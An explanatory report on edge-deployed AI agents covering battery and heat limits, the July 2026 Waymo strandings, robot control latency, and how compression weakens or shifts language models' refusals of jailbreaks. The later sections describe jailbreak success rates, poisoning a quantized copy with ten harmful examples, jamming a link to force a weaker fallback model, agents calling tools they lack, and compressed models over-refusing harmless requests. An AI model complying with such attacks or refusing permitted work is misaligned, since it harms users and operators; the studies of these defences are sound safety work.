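The laptop used 12% of its battery in 20 runs, which took less than six minutes in total by the paper's timings. This suggests a full battery would last about 45 minutes, rather than the two to three hours of continuous use the paper projects.

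Its figure for the Hailo system also needs caution. The researchers measured 1.9 watts for the chip and board together while the model was running, but list the same system's idle power as about 3.5 watts. They had no separate sensor on the chip's power supply, so the measurement probably missed part of the consumption. Measuring power at the plug would give a more reliable figure for choosing a battery for this hardware.

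A battery also has to hold enough energy for the fallback. An agent that works until the battery is empty cannot close a motorized valve, fly home or pull over.

### Why the limits arrive together

Tests should cover these limits together, because emergencies tend to strain memory, cooling and battery at the same time. When something goes wrong at the pumping station, more sensors send readings, and send them more often, so the prompt gets longer and takes up more memory. The designer may also want the agent to check its decisions more carefully. All this work runs on the same chip, which heats up and slows down while draining the battery faster.

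The table compares a quiet day with an emergency for the 3-billion-weight model above. Its figures are based on assumed reading speeds of 500 tokens a second when the device is cool and 300 when it is hot. In the emergency, a second model of the same size also reads the whole prompt and outputs a 10-token verdict on the planned action.

| Step | Quiet day | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt | 500 tokens, 1 second | 3,000 tokens, 10 seconds |
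| Generate a 60-token command | 2 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Check the command with a second model | None | 10.6 seconds |
| Total | 3 seconds | 24 seconds |

The agent takes eight times as long to act, although heat has cut its speed by only 40%. Most of the delay comes from reading the longer prompt twice. If the same model did the check, it could reuse its stored results and skip most of the second reading, but it might repeat its mistake. Running two models also takes another 1.7 gigabytes of memory just when the context needs more.

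The pump adds 0.8 cubic metres in 24 seconds, which matters little unless the tank is almost full, but a moving robot or car could do a lot of damage in that time.

The figures in the table are invented, but ThermE measured the effect of prompt length on a real device. At 30°C, lengthening the prompt from 128 to 1,024 tokens increased the wait for the first token from 1.1 to 7.6 seconds and made each later token 36% slower.

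Designers can reduce the pile-up by deciding beforehand what the agent will leave out in an emergency. It could read only the level sensor and the last few alarms, and reply with a five-token code instead of a 60-token command. With a 300-token prompt, even the hot chip would need only about 1.3 seconds. However, the shortened prompt might leave out the reading that explains the emergency.

### Empty batteries in San Francisco, 4 July 2026

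Robotaxis in San Francisco have run out of energy while stuck in traffic. On the evening of 4 July 2026, crowds gathered to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in the Presidio, the parkland at the bridge's southern end, and some lost power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

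Waymo said extreme congestion had caused some of its cars to run out of battery power while idling, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. An electric car needs no energy to stand still, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep running. If these systems drew 2 kilowatts, a car with 6 kilowatt-hours left would run out in three hours. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo's statement gave neither the cars' remaining charge nor their power use.

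Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reverses the cause and effect, saying that dead cars produced the hours-long gridlock. Both accounts could be partly right, because a car that runs out of charge in a traffic lane prolongs the jam, and the longer jam drains the batteries of the cars behind it.

The city's account suggests that batteries were only part of the problem. In a letter to California's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars had struggled with the growing traffic and crowds even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, cars had stopped in travel lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. The passages of the letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) do not mention empty batteries. It is also unclear how many cars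 ran out of charge, though Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, says "several" of the dozens that stalled did.

The cars may also have lacked enough remote help. Many people in the area said they had lost mobile phone service, although it is not known whether the cars did too. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

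After most stops in the December blackout, the cars drove on by themselves, but a car with an empty battery cannot do that. Somebody has to reach it through the traffic, so more assistants would not have been enough. Trock reports that Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to clear the cars.

A minimum charge could prevent this. Before a car enters an area where it may get stuck, its battery should hold enough energy for the longest likely wait plus the drive out. With a 4-hour wait at 2 kilowatts and 3 kilowatt-hours for the drive, the minimum is 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 kilowatt-hours, so the car with 6 kilowatt-hours should have gone to charge first. The date of the fireworks was known in advance, so Waymo could have applied this rule that afternoon, though blackouts come without warning.

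## How slow decisions cause physical errors

A robot arm that works with moving objects has much less time to decide than the pumping station. The arm's model may correctly work out where a plate was when the camera took the picture, but if the plate has since moved a few centimetres, the arm will set a bowl down in the wrong place. A more accurate model would make the same mistake if it took as long.

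### Action chunks and stale observations

Most research on this problem concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. A robot arm typically needs a new command about every 50 milliseconds, and many of these models cannot run that fast, so each time they run they predict a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before switching to a newer one. The number of actions it carries out is called the execution horizon.

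Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, define observation staleness as the average time between a camera image and the actions based on it. Under synchronous control, the robot stops and waits while the model runs, and the staleness is

(H − 1)/2 + L

control steps. A control step is the time one action takes, H is the execution horizon, and L is the inference latency counted in control steps. The first action in a chunk starts L steps after the image and the last one starts L + H − 1 steps after it, so the average is halfway between.

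With five actions per chunk, a latency of two steps and 50 milliseconds per step, the staleness is (5 − 1)/2 + 2 = 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds. An object moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in that time.

Half of this staleness comes from the chunk itself, so even an instantaneous model would act on images that were 100 milliseconds old on average. With 50 actions per chunk, the average would be over 1.2 seconds even without latency. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) varied how many of 50 predicted actions a simulated arm carried out before using a new image. The arm succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it carried out 16 actions, but in only 19 when it carried out all 50. The model's latency was almost the same in both cases and the objects did not move by themselves, so the arm probably failed because it went too long without correcting its own small errors.

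### Success rates with moving targets

In most robot benchmarks the objects stay still, so a slow model finishes later but does not fail more often. Wen's group took four tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, and made the targets move at 0.001 to 0.2 metres per second. The arm had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet, or pull open a moving cabinet's drawer.

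The researchers added 0 to 250 milliseconds of latency and tested three public models: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2. They ran 200 attempts for each setting and extended the deadlines to cover the added delay, so that the arm would not fail just because it ran out of time.

When targets moved at 0.1 metres per second, 100 milliseconds of latency reduced π0.5's success rate at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up the bowl fell much less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed the results by only a few percentage points.

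The tasks differ partly in how much precision they require. The bowl's centre must end up within 3 centimetres of the plate's, while the basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide. A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 2 centimetres during an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, which is two-thirds of the allowed error.

Pauses can also make a robot arm fall behind a moving target. The models were trained on demonstrations with still objects, and π0.5 moved the arm at nearly the same pace however fast the target was. With 200 milliseconds of latency, stopping to wait cut the arm's average approach speed by 34% in the basket task, so it fell behind the basket. Pauses made it hard to keep up with the moving drawer as well.

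Moving the plate's starting point was also enough to make GR00T N1.7 fail more often. With no latency and an almost still plate, it set the bowl down successfully in only 56% of attempts, compared with about 97% in LIBERO's original layouts.

### Moving while the model runs

Under asynchronous control, the robot keeps carrying out an earlier chunk of actions while the model prepares the next one. In the "lazy" version, the robot requests a new chunk so that it arrives just as the current one ends. In the "continuous" version, the model starts preparing another chunk as soon as it finishes one. The table applies the benchmark's formulas to a latency of 100 milliseconds, with five actions per chunk in the synchronous and lazy modes.

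| Mode | Average staleness | Model runs per second | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 200 milliseconds | 2.9 | 100 milliseconds after every five actions |
| Lazy asynchronous | 200 milliseconds | 4 | None |
| Continuous asynchronous | 125 milliseconds | 10 | None |

In the basket task, with 200 milliseconds of latency and a speed of 0.1 metres per second, switching from synchronous to lazy control raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%. Lazy control acts on images just as old as those used in synchronous control, so most of the gain must have come from removing the pauses. GR00T N1.7's success rate rose only from 30% to 32%.

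Precise tasks need fresher images, which continuous control provides if the model is fast. At a latency of 50 milliseconds, continuous control raised π0.5's success rate from 51.5% to 70% on the task of setting the bowl down on a plate moving at 0.125 metres per second. At 200 milliseconds, neither asynchronous mode reliably restored success on the bowl tasks. At 250 milliseconds, both modes reduced success on the basket task from 93% to 76% when the basket was almost still. At that latency, the arm was using only the later half of each chunk, which is probably less accurate.

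Continuous control also keeps the processor busy all the time, so the chip may overheat and slow down, which shrinks the advantage.

Switching chunks mid-movement can make the arm jerk. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared six asynchronous methods on a real two-armed robot that folded T-shirts. The simplest method replaces the old chunk with the new one as soon as it arrives. In one run, this made the commanded angle of an arm joint jump by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees). That method folded the shirt in 19 of 30 attempts, compared with 29 of 30 for Legato, which trains the model to continue smoothly from the previous chunk. A sudden swing of that size could also injure someone standing beside the robot.

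### Tests on real robots

Wen and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment on a small real robot arm, the SO-101, controlled by MolmoAct2. The arm succeeded in every attempt with still targets, whatever the latency. When a small bag moved at 0.02 metres per second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced successful grasps from three in five attempts to none. The arm dropped the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second in two of five attempts under synchronous control, four under lazy control and all five under continuous control.

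These results agree with the simulation, but there were only five attempts per setting. If the setting had no effect, seven successes in ten attempts would still split five and two, in either direction, one time in six. The simulated results are much stronger evidence for the size of the effect.

Nguyen and colleagues found that adding up to 2 seconds of delay to a real two-armed robot called ALOHA had almost no effect on its success rate. It succeeded in nine or ten of ten attempts at every delay. The scene was nearly still and the robot waited for each answer, so the delay slowed it down but didn't make its information wrong. The same delay could therefore be dangerous if a person reached across a table while a robot was clearing it.

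### How long models take on a robot's own computer

Some onboard computers have longer delays than those in these experiments. In *EagleVLA*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed π0.5 on a Jetson Orin, the compact Nvidia computer that also overheated in the hot-chamber test. With ordinary software, one run took 1.42 seconds at the 50-watt setting and 2.29 seconds at 30 watts. A desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, took 0.076 seconds, but the researchers estimate that carrying one would cut a robot's battery life to about a sixth.

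A latency of 1.42 seconds rounds up to 29 control steps of 50 milliseconds. With five actions per chunk, the staleness is 2 + 29 = 31 steps, or 1.55 seconds. An object moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 15.5 centimetres in that time, more than the width of the basket's opening.

EagleVLA reduced a full run to 0.271 seconds, mostly by reusing preparatory work from earlier runs and keeping intermediate results on the graphics processor. The vla.cpp software takes 0.893 seconds on the same computer. EagleVLA also adds a small module that predicts how the scene will look after the robot's next few movements. When the module's confidence is high, the system plans from that prediction instead of processing a new image, which is slow. This raised the rate of new plans from 0.7 to about 1.5 per second, and the faster software raised it further to 10.3.

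The paper gives the system's average reaction time as 97 milliseconds, which seems too low for unexpected events. Judging from the design, a robot that skips the new image cannot react to a hand that has just entered the scene, and the module's confidence cannot fall in response to an image it has not received. The robot would detect the hand only after the next full run.

The speed-up still made a large difference on a real robot with a different model. A basic asynchronous setup on the Orin failed all ten attempts to fold a piece of clothing, while EagleVLA succeeded in eight and the desktop card in seven.

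Newer hardware helps some models more than others. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on the Jetson Thor, the Orin's successor, and measured latencies from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Model size explained only 9% of the variation. The number of sequential steps mattered far more, and the slowest model wrote out its actions as 208 separate tokens. Better software and lower-precision weights cut π0.5's latency from 318 to 44 milliseconds, but the fastest software supported only two of the 18 models.

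Only 10 of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested produced actions as fast as the simulated robot used them. Even those 10 may act on old images. The benchmark divides a model's latency by the number of actions it predicts at once, so a slow model can pass by predicting many actions at a time.

The model causes only part of the delay. On their T-shirt robot, Wu and colleagues found that an image took about 50 milliseconds to reach the computer and that the arm took another 15 to respond to a command. Adding the 62 milliseconds that π0.5 took on a desktop graphics card brings the total to 127 milliseconds, excluding network and queue time, and the model accounts for less than half of that.

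### Onboard delay and network delay

Moving the model to a remote processor speeds up computation but adds network delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates the total time for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The onboard figure is for a Jetson Thor, and the others are for a B100, a data-centre chip.

| Where the model runs | Estimated latency |
|---|---|
| On the robot | 53 milliseconds |
| Nearby server over 5G | 28 milliseconds |
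| Nearby server over 4G | 73 milliseconds |
| Distant data centre over 4G | 273 milliseconds |

By these estimates, the remote processor is faster unless the network is slow or the data centre is far away, but the estimates assume nearly ideal software. Yang and colleagues measured 448 milliseconds for π0 on the Thor with ordinary software, more than eight times the estimate. *X-World* (2026) reports 91 milliseconds per update in a real installation with a remote processor, including 46 for the model and 32 for the network. A good connection can therefore make remote control much faster than an unoptimized onboard model.

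But network delay varies more, and a variable delay can be worse than a constant one with the same average, because a controller can correct for a known delay. If the delay is always 200 milliseconds and the target moves at 0.1 metres per second, the arm can aim 2 centimetres ahead. If one answer then takes 1.2 seconds, the arm will still aim 2 centimetres ahead and miss by 10 centimetres.

Some systems also fail abruptly beyond a certain delay. In simulated remote driving, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that the car stayed in its lane reliably up to a one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds, but that its completion rate had collapsed at 225 milliseconds. The study tested only constant delays, but its results suggest that a varying delay could cause failures even when its average is tolerable. For example, a delay that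 alternated evenly between 40 and 240 milliseconds would average 140 but exceed 150 half the time.

Designers can make a variable delay constant by holding early messages until the late ones would have arrived. *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021) notes that modern video streaming does this with a jitter buffer. However, this makes every message nearly as late as the slowest. Designers also have to choose a maximum delay, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) warns that its own method may fail unexpectedly if the real delay exceeds that limit.

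Variation in delay is not always harmful. In tests of a large remotely operated arm, *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems* (2025) found that a fixed delay of 150 milliseconds caused larger errors than one that varied between 0 and 150 milliseconds. The varying delay had the same maximum but averaged half as long. For safety, the longest likely delay is usually a more useful figure than the average or the amount of variation.

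### How delay lengthens the stopping distance

The same reasoning applies to a robot that drives around a warehouse. If it travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, it needs

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. At 1.5 metres per second with braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the braking part is 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres. The rest depends on the delay.

| Delay before braking | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
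|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.30 metres | 1.05 metres |
| 1.4 seconds | 2.10 metres | 2.85 metres |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.20 metres | 4.95 metres |

The 1.4-second row is for π0.5 on the Orin with ordinary software. The last row is the worst case for the same setup, when a person steps out just after the camera has taken a picture. The robot then has to finish that run of the model and complete another before it can respond.

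Better brakes would help little, because in the slow cases the robot covers most of its stopping distance before it starts braking. The robot could drive more slowly instead, but to stop within 1.05 metres despite a 1.4-second delay, it would have to limit its speed to about 0.65 metres per second, less than half its original speed.

### A fast controller beneath a slow planner

The usual remedy is to have a slow model decide where to go while a fast controller keeps the machine stable and reacts to its immediate surroundings. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for drones. A conventional flight controller keeps the drone level, and a small vision-language-action model on a Jetson Orin provides guidance such as a heading or speed. The model takes 51 milliseconds to produce a short guidance command and 150 to 165 milliseconds to describe the scene. The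 description helps a human supervisor but does not steer the drone directly.

The LiteVLA-H paper reports about 20 commands and 6.7 descriptions per second from the same computer. At the measured speeds, either task alone would occupy the model for the whole second (20 × 51 milliseconds, or 6.7 × 150 milliseconds), so the model can reach both rates at once only if the tasks can run together without slowing each other down. Yang and colleagues found that the two main parts of another model, π0.5, slow each other down on such computers because they compete for memory bandwidth. LiteVLA-H's timing also leaves out the camera, the flight controller and the drone's physical response. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs broader flight tests.

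Dividing the work between the cloud and the robot makes robots more tolerant of delay. The cloud-edge controller described earlier, whose onboard part never waits for the cloud, has since been tested on a real arm in a small trial. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* reports that with one second of added delay, the arm placed a toy in a box in eight of ten attempts, and in seven of ten when the target moved while the arm was reaching. A rival method that predicts only the robot's own future position failed every time.

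A fast controller can smoothly carry out a plan that is out of date. In *AsyncShield*, Yang, Chu and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot that followed a cloud model's directions among moving obstacles. A method that smoothly joined successive plans succeeded in 40% of runs with a steady 200-millisecond delay. Its success rate fell to 30% when the network had occasional long delays, lost messages and brief outages, and some of its smooth paths led straight into obstacles.

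AsyncShield corrects each old plan for the distance the robot has travelled since the image was taken, and an onboard controller uses a laser scanner to avoid obstacles. AsyncShield succeeded in 80% of runs on the good network and 76.7% on the bad one. The scanner can detect obstacles, but it can't detect that the robot's destination has changed or that the door it was heading for is now closed. *AceVLN* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robots that reuse old guidance, which contains no new directions when the old ones become inadequate.

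The fast controller therefore needs a limit on how old a plan may be. Williams and colleagues recommend that drones reject outdated commands and hover, brake or return home instead. The right limit depends on speed and surroundings. A machine travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in the second after a plan is made, which may be acceptable in an empty corridor but not in a crowded one. The limit only helps while the controller that enforces it is running, which is one reason to add a way to stop the machine that does not depend on the same computer.

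## How compression changes a model's safety behaviour

Most language models on edge devices are compressed copies, because the originals need more memory than the devices have. Developers usually test the original for safety and then check only that the copy still answers well. Researchers who tested compressed copies for safety found that some refuse far fewer harmful requests than the originals, while others refuse about as many or more.

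### Rounding a model's weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16. If the list runs from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the weights 0.34, 0.17 and −0.38 become 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4.

Imagine a tiny model that converts a request into three numbers, multiplies them by these weights, and refuses if the total is above zero. For a request that produces the numbers 3, 1 and 3, the original model calculates

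3 × 0.34 + 1 × 0.17 − 3 × 0.38 = 0.05

and refuses. The compressed copy calculates

3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.1

and complies. A more blatant request might produce 6, 1 and 3. The totals are then 1.07 and 0.8, and both versions refuse. Rounding mostly changes close decisions.

Real models have billions of weights, and their refusals depend on many sums. Quantization software also divides the weights into groups and stores a separate scale for each group. If a group of 64 4-bit weights needs 32 extra bits, the average is 4 + 32 ÷ 64 = 4.5 bits per weight. Programs choose the groups, scales and rounding differently, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can contain different weights, and both copies differ from the model the developer tested.

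### When answers stay good but refusals fall

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, measuring the quality of each version's ordinary answers and how often it refused harmful requests. The six models came from four families, and the largest had about 7 billion weights.

In nine combinations, quality improved or fell by less than 2 percentage points, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, even though its answers scored 8 points higher on similarity to reference answers. A team that tested safety only when quality had dropped would have approved all nine versions.

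Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. The other formats in the table belong to GGUF, a file type common on personal computers. The number in each of their names is roughly the number of bits per weight.

| Format | Versions tested | Versions with stable quality but far fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals, according to an AI judge |
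|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The remaining six combinations were the reference versions. The AI judge's figures are smaller than the losses of up to 68 points, which come from another measure of refusal. The difference matters for the Q3_K_S version in the third column, because its refusals fell by 13.6 points on that other measure but by at most 8.2 according to the judge, which is below Kadadekar's 10-point threshold. The largest AWQ and GPTQ changes exceed 50 points on both measures.

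AWQ's effect is sometimes smaller. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports results on an English test of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. AWQ reduced Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers from 83.3% to 80.6% and raised Gemma-7B's from 92.9% to 93.7%. Model size may explain part of the difference, because Kadadekar's largest losses were in a model with 1 billion weights. But a Mistral model with 7 billion also lost 12 to 16 points.

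### Shifts in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. Kaya pre-registered the main tests, writing them down before collecting the data, but in a private record rather than a public registry.

In one test, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8% of the same prompts. Fifty-four prompts worked only on the original, and 13 worked only on the copy.

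The copy had not become better at recognizing harm. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks. Such a model might mistake an urgent order at the pumping station, like "ignore the normal schedule and drain the tank now", for a jailbreak.

Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. According to an AI judge, the original produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%. By Kaya's labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6.0 to 33.4). The copy showed no clear change on the ordinary jailbreak prompts. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

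If the original model refuses a request and the compressed copy answers it, that one difference is poor evidence of a general shift in behaviour. In the test with supplied openings, the 8-bit copies had almost the same overall rates as the originals, yet the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10% of requests. A tiny difference early in a reply can change the rest of it.

### The pattern of the rounding error matters

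Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the models in the same way. In the tiny model above, rounding changes the weights by −0.04, +0.03 and −0.02, which lowers the total from 0.05 to −0.1. Kaya gave the real models three kinds of artificial error that matched the real one in size:

- **Mirrored errors** have the opposite sign. In the tiny model, the total rises to 0.20, so it refuses more firmly.
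- **Shuffled errors** are the real errors assigned to different weights. In the order +0.03, −0.04, −0.02, they give a total of 0.04, and the tiny model still refuses.
- **Random errors** are noise of the same overall size.

If only the size mattered, all of these would have shifted the real models in the same direction as quantization did.

| Type of error | Change in Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks | Change in Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations |
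|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | −10.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Mirrored | +3.7 points | −3.0 points |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | −1.1 points | +0.4 points |

Neither mirrored result is statistically significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result of real rounding. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the specific errors. The evidence is less clear for Llama, whose three shuffled versions changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points. Up to a third of Llama's shift may not depend on the sign of the errors.

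Two common shortcuts, checking how well a model predicts ordinary text and counting its bits per weight, would miss these shifts. When Kaya applied only half of the real compression error to Llama, the model complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks but predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model, but another format with the same 5 bits per weight shifted Qwen. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's.

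Kadadekar found mostly large drops in refusals and Kaya found shifts in both directions, but both conclude that developers must test the safety of each compressed version directly. Kaya advises comparing each version with the original model and using 8-bit quantization where memory allows. The comparison should include both harmless and harmful requests, and developers should repeat it whenever they change the quantization software or its settings.

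Kadadekar offers a first check that takes less work, which detects changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten suspicious versions (the nine above and a borderline case) and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the check on the same 45 versions, so it may work less well on others.

### Do larger models hold up better?

*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakened a smaller model's resistance to harmful requests, but not a larger model's. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 28.1% to 32.5% after compression for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, but fell from 9.0% to 8.3% for the version with 13 billion.

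The compressed 13-billion-parameter model takes up 7.0 gigabytes, about half as much as the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, and it complied with far fewer harmful requests. A heavily compressed large model may therefore be safer than an uncompressed small one, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 harmful prompts before and after 4-bit quantization. They report how many answers changed between refusal and compliance and how many refusals were lost. The last column of the table shows the difference between these two counts.

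| Model | Weights | Answers that changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that larger models are more resilient, with exceptions. Gemma-2-2B changed less than any other model, and Mistral-7B changed almost as much as the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Five of the six compressed copies gained at least as many refusals as they lost, although the researchers describe compression as systematically weakening the models' safeguards. Lost refusals are still dangerous because an attacker can try many prompts until one works.

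The test was also crude. It counted any reply that contained a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, even if the reply went on to help.

### Repairing a compressed model or filtering its requests

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair the compressed model itself. The method gives the original and the compressed copy the same prompts, then trains the copy to prefer the original's answers, changing only the weights that seem most important for safety. In one 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B, the repair cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 42.3% to 1.8%, close to the original's 0.3%. The repair took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. With 2 bits per weight, 12.4% of harmful requests still succeeded after the repair.

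Some quantization methods adjust the model using example conversations. In the same experiments, ten harmful examples were enough to raise the success rate of attacks on one quantized copy to 85.3%. Developers who download a ready-made copy usually cannot see which examples its maker used.

Q-resafe tested only two models, both with 7 billion weights. A repaired copy is another version of the model, so it needs its own safety test.

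MOMAT filters requests to the model without changing the model itself. It compares each request with a library of harmful and harmless examples, and a small classifier decides whether to block it. On one test, attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time against compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and 68.2% of the time against compressed versions of Mistral-7B, but none succeeded with the filter. The filter blocked no more harmless requests than the models already refused.

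The perfect score may not extend to new kinds of attack, because the researchers chose test categories that matched the library's. On a Raspberry Pi 5, searching the library took about 150 milliseconds per request, not counting the time to convert the request into a searchable form. The library has 162,084 entries of about 4 kilobytes each, or roughly 660 megabytes. The paper's much faster search times come from a simulation of a special memory chip.

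### Errors in tool use

An edge agent also has to choose the right tool and follow procedures. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1 to 3% on tool use and planning but by 10 to 15% on realistic applications.

A compressed agent can make more errors along the way even when its final score barely changes. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that helped simulated customers with phone problems. After 4-bit quantization, Gemma-4-31B's score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that went to tools it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for airplane mode.

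The score held up because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation, so the agent could usually try again. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with only two failures allowed, the gap between the original and the copy grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They warn that many real systems tolerate fewer failures than the test did, particularly where actions are irreversible. For example, an agent that starts the wrong pump at the pumping station may not get a second attempt.

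Compression mostly made the original model's existing mistakes more frequent. All but three of the compressed copy's 1,646 wrong calls were to tools that the original had also called wrongly. Testing the original can therefore reveal mistakes that compression may make more common. Showing the agent its list of tools after each failed call reduced the share of wrong calls to 2.9%.

Most models in this study were less affected. Errors rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and task, and the smallest model, with 9 billion weights, showed no increase. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) tested two models closer to the size that edge devices can run, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Neither 8-bit nor 4-bit copies were consistently better at recovering from failed tool calls, but the paper used only 20 tasks.

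Other kinds of compression can cause different errors. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, asked compressed models to list the steps of a written procedure. One method, which replaces large tables of weights with smaller approximations, made Mistral-7B add an average of 1.7 steps that did not belong, although the model still passed the usual quality check. An extra step in a pump's restart procedure could be an order to open a valve. Quantization caused extra steps only when its errors were large.

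### Switching to a smaller model when the link drops

Meyer and Larmanjat advise switching an agent to a local model during an outage, but the switch changes the agent's judgement just when remote supervision is weakest. They suggest a distilled model, which is a small model trained to imitate a larger one, and a device may run it in compressed form. They also note that constrained devices may lack the power for heavy security filters, so the agent could lose its usual safety checks along with its usual model.

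Averages can hide this change. Suppose a cloud model wrongly carries out 1% of dangerous orders, the local model carries out 10%, and the link is down 2% of the time. If dangerous orders arrive at a steady rate, the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%,

which looks almost as good as the cloud model's. During an outage, however, the risk is ten times as high. An attacker who can jam the connection can choose to face the weaker model every time.

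The local model may also take over halfway through a task. Kaya's test with supplied openings is roughly comparable, because the model had to continue a reply that another model had begun. In that test, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often than the original did, but it showed no clear change when it started its own replies. A fallback model could therefore pass a safety test that uses fresh prompts and still continue an unsafe plan that another model had started.

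Developers should therefore test the handover itself by cutting the link at different points in a task. They can also give the local model less authority than the cloud model, for example by not letting it change the tank's maximum level.

### Safety filters that run on the device

Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, built a filter that checks each action a phone agent proposes before the phone carries it out. The filter is a small model that keeps a running record of what the user has authorized. In one example, an agent looks up a payment recipient's number but later selects a different person to pay, and the filter must block the transfer before the agent confirms it.

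The researchers tested it on 210 recorded tasks that ended in a violation, each paired with a harmless version. The tasks covered payments, messages, travel bookings and physical devices, including a simulated car that an agent could unlock remotely. The 2-billion-weight version stopped 76.2% of violations and intervened too early in 5.2% of cases. The same base model without the special training stopped 64.5% but intervened too early in 58.6%.

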